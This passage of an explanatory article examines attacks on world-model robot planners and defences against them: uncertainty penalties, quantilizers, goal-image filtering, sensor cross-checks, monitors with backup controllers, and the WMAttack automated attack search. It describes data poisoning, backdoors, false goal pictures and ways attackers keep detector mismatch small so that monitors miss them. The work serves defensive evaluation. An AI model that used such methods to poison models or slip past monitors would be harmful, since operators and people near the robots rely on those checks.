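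Liu et al. and Wang et al. therefore both recommend that safety checks rely on separate evidence. A laser scanner that stops the wheels when someone is within a metre can work without a camera, an encoder or a world model. But it can't recognise a bag that is about to spill, so robots may need both kinds of protection.

### What cautious planning costs

A planner can also be more cautious about its own predictions. One method is to train several world models and penalise plans on which they disagree:

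C = average predicted cost + κ × spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the predicted costs, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the delivery robot has three models and uses κ = 1. In the first case, an attacker has corrupted one model so that it predicts a risk of 0 on the direct route, while the other two correctly predict 3. In the second case, there is no attack, but the detour is a new road, and the models predict risks of 0, 1 and 2 for it.

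| Case | Planner | Direct | Detour | Long way | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One corrupted model | Average only | 8 | 9 | 11 | Direct |
| One corrupted model | Cautious | 10.8 | 9 | 11 | Detour |
| New road, no attack | Average only | 10 | 9 | 11 | Detour |
| New road, no attack | Cautious | 10 | 10.6 | 11 | Direct |

Penalizing uncertainty defeats the attack in the first case. In the second, it raises the robot's true cost from 9 to 10 and triples its risk, because the dangerous route is the familiar one. A planner with this penalty still needs a safety rule, since the penalty doesn't steer it away from dangers it knows well.

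An attacker may also defeat the penalty. Models trained on the same poisoned recordings could make the same mistake, so their predictions would agree. The attacker could also make the models disagree about the best route, which would drive the robot away from it.

Wang and colleagues cite several systems that use such penalties, including MOPO, which penalises uncertain predictions when it learns from recorded data. They point out that better task performance doesn't show that a system is physically safe, and that the benefit of the penalties depends on whether the uncertainty estimate captures the errors that affect decisions. These estimates may become unreliable when the system meets unfamiliar conditions.

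Another approach is to keep plans close to the recorded data. Crosby and colleagues' planner samples near an existing policy's actions, so it exploits its model's errors less, but it can miss good plans that the policy would never produce. Distance from the data also isn't a reliable way to detect adversarial plans, since it didn't identify the ones that CEM found.

A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction of plans drawn from some ordinary distribution, instead of taking the plan with the lowest predicted cost. If a planner draws 300 plans and picks at random from the best 30, it will choose any particular plan at most one time in 30, even if an attacker has made that plan look perfect. But if the attacker gives a whole region of plans falsely low predicted costs, as in the backdoored LeWorldModel, plans from that region could fill all 30 places.

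A quantilizer that picks at random between the two lowest-cost routes of the three has an average cost of 9.5. An attack that makes the direct route appear to have the lowest cost doesn't change this average, because the quantilizer still picks between the direct route and the detour. An ordinary planner's cost is 9 without the attack and 10 with it, so randomising lowers the average cost only if attacks affect more than half of all trips.

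Quantilization offers a better tradeoff when good plans are plentiful. Everitt and colleagues find that it may help when states with high rewards greatly outnumber corrupt ones. It might also have barely reduced performance in Zhang and Li's PointMaze tests, where a random plan from the final batch did as well as the top one.

### Checking what the planner sees

Defences against false images try to remove the attacker's changes, detect them or make the model less sensitive to them. For example, the robot could try to remove them by smoothing the goal picture. It could blur the picture, or add random noise to several copies and average their embeddings. Common image filters weakened TRAP's patch but didn't stop it.

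Averaging over faint noise probably wouldn't stop the attack on LeWorldModel's goal picture either, because such noise barely moves the embedding. Unless altered pictures are much more sensitive to noise than real ones, the average would stay close to the false goal. Stronger noise might stop the attack, but it could also make the planner fail even without an attack.

Bhosikar and colleagues suggest comparing the goal picture with the first camera image, which should work best when most of the scene doesn't change. In a simulator like Push-T, the background is the same in both pictures, so subtracting one from the other would reveal faint tampering there. Real cameras add noise, and lighting varies during the day, so the same tampering would be harder to see. An attacker could also alter only the block, which is supposed to look different in the two pictures.

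A robot with several sensors can compare their readings. If the camera shows a clear path but a laser scanner detects an obstacle, the robot shouldn't trust either until it has looked again. Liu and colleagues point to SAVIOR, which applies this idea to autonomous vehicles by checking measurements against physical laws. But false measurements can also be consistent. Wang and colleagues describe learned attacks on conventional controllers that increase the error in the estimated state while keeping the mismatch measured by the detector small. LeWorldModel's monitor has a similar weakness, and it misses false goal pictures completely.

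Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. It made gradient-based planning with DINO-WM much more successful, but Parthasarathy and colleagues measured success on ordinary tasks rather than under attack. Their method also doesn't change the encoder, which computes the goal embedding, so a false goal picture would produce the same false goal as before. Protecting against that attack would require adversarially training the encoder, which could be difficult because the encoder still has to detect when the block really moves by a few pixels.

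Researchers have tested adversarial training on planners with no attacker present, and image filters on world-model agents under attack. No one has tested comparing the goal picture with the first frame.

### After the alarm

Detecting an attack is useful only if the robot can then do something safe. Wang and colleagues explain that a monitor needs a backup controller and a rule for when to switch to it. Liu and colleagues list several safe responses, including stopping, slowing down, replanning, gathering more sensor data and asking a person for help.

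Stopping, replanning and asking a person can each be unsafe. A drone can't switch off its motors in flight, and a delivery robot that stops in the middle of a road may cause an accident. Replanning doesn't help if the goal or the cost is still false. Asking a person takes time, and the person may trust a convincing but false prediction on the screen.

The robot also has to react early enough. Suppose it is travelling at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to recognise an attack, and then slows by 2 metres per second each second. It travels one metre before it starts to brake and another before it stops, so it can't stop in time if the attack begins when it is less than two metres from a person. A monitor that runs only when the planner does could be much slower to react, since V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action.

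False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. If it wrongly flags 5% of normal clips, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent clips is 64%. An attacker could also set off the alarm on purpose, which would keep the robot from working if it always responds by stopping.

The backup controller should be simple and use inputs that the attacker is unlikely to control. After an alarm, the robot shouldn't learn from its recent recordings until someone has checked them. Otherwise, false data from the attack could end up in the next version of the world model.

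### Searching for attacks that break the defence

A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it was weak. In *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) automate the search for stronger attacks. Their system chooses among several methods for altering camera images and adjusts settings such as how much each pixel may change and the number of optimisation steps.

WMAttack starts its search by looking up attack settings that worked on agents with similar internal representations. It then runs attacks, measures the results and uses them to propose new settings with help from a language model. Attacks score higher if they reduce the agent's reward and change its actions, and lower if they are slow or give inconsistent results.

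If 5% of the possible settings give a strong attack, 10 random attempts have a 40% chance of including at least one. If 20% do, the chance is 89%. A search that focuses on promising settings raises the share of strong attacks among the settings it tries, so it can find one without many more attempts.

The table shows the average loss of reward on a normalised scale, where higher numbers mean stronger attacks. The second method is an existing automated search that the researchers adapted from attacks on language models.

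| Agent | Tasks | Random search | Adapted search | WMAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 26 Atari games | 0.446 | 0.497 | 1.034 |
| DreamerV3 | 20 control tasks | 0.352 | 0.319 | 0.682 |
| TD-MPC2 | 10 control tasks | Not reported | Not reported | 0.621 |

An evaluator using random search would have found less than half of the damage that WMAttack found on the Atari games. But WMAttack took about 106 minutes on those games, compared with 73 for random search, and twice as long as random search on the control tasks. A separate test of its components on Atari found a much smaller benefit. The full system reached 0.665, while a version without either of its two main parts reached 0.615. The results are good evidence that evaluators should search harder, but weaker evidence that they should use WMAttack to do it.

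An agent that survives WMAttack could still be vulnerable, because Guo and colleagues don't claim that it finds the strongest possible attack. WMAttack attacks only the images an agent sees while running, and doesn't falsify rewards, poison training data or change weights. It measures lost reward, not injuries or whether the attacker got the outcome they wanted. As with TRAP, the TD-MPC2 result is the most relevant to planners.

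A test of a defended cost function should let the attacker know how the defence works and search for ways around it. Liu and colleagues recommend measuring how often the system wrongly predicts that an action is safe, how long it takes to detect an attack and how long it takes to recover. They also recommend continuing the test after the attack ends, in case corrupted data or memories still affect the robot. The tester should also run the robot with the same defence but no attack, because a robot that refuses every task would pass any test that counts only accidents.

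The safety filter for the bag of sweets would be a good place to test the danger of sharing a world model between planner and filter, since it uses DINO-WM, which SWAAP has already poisoned in planning tests. An experimenter could poison the planner's world model and compare three robots: one with no filter, one whose filter uses the same poisoned model, and one whose filter uses a separate model trained on clean data. If sharing a model is as dangerous as it seems, the second robot would spill nearly as often as the first, and the third would spill much less.
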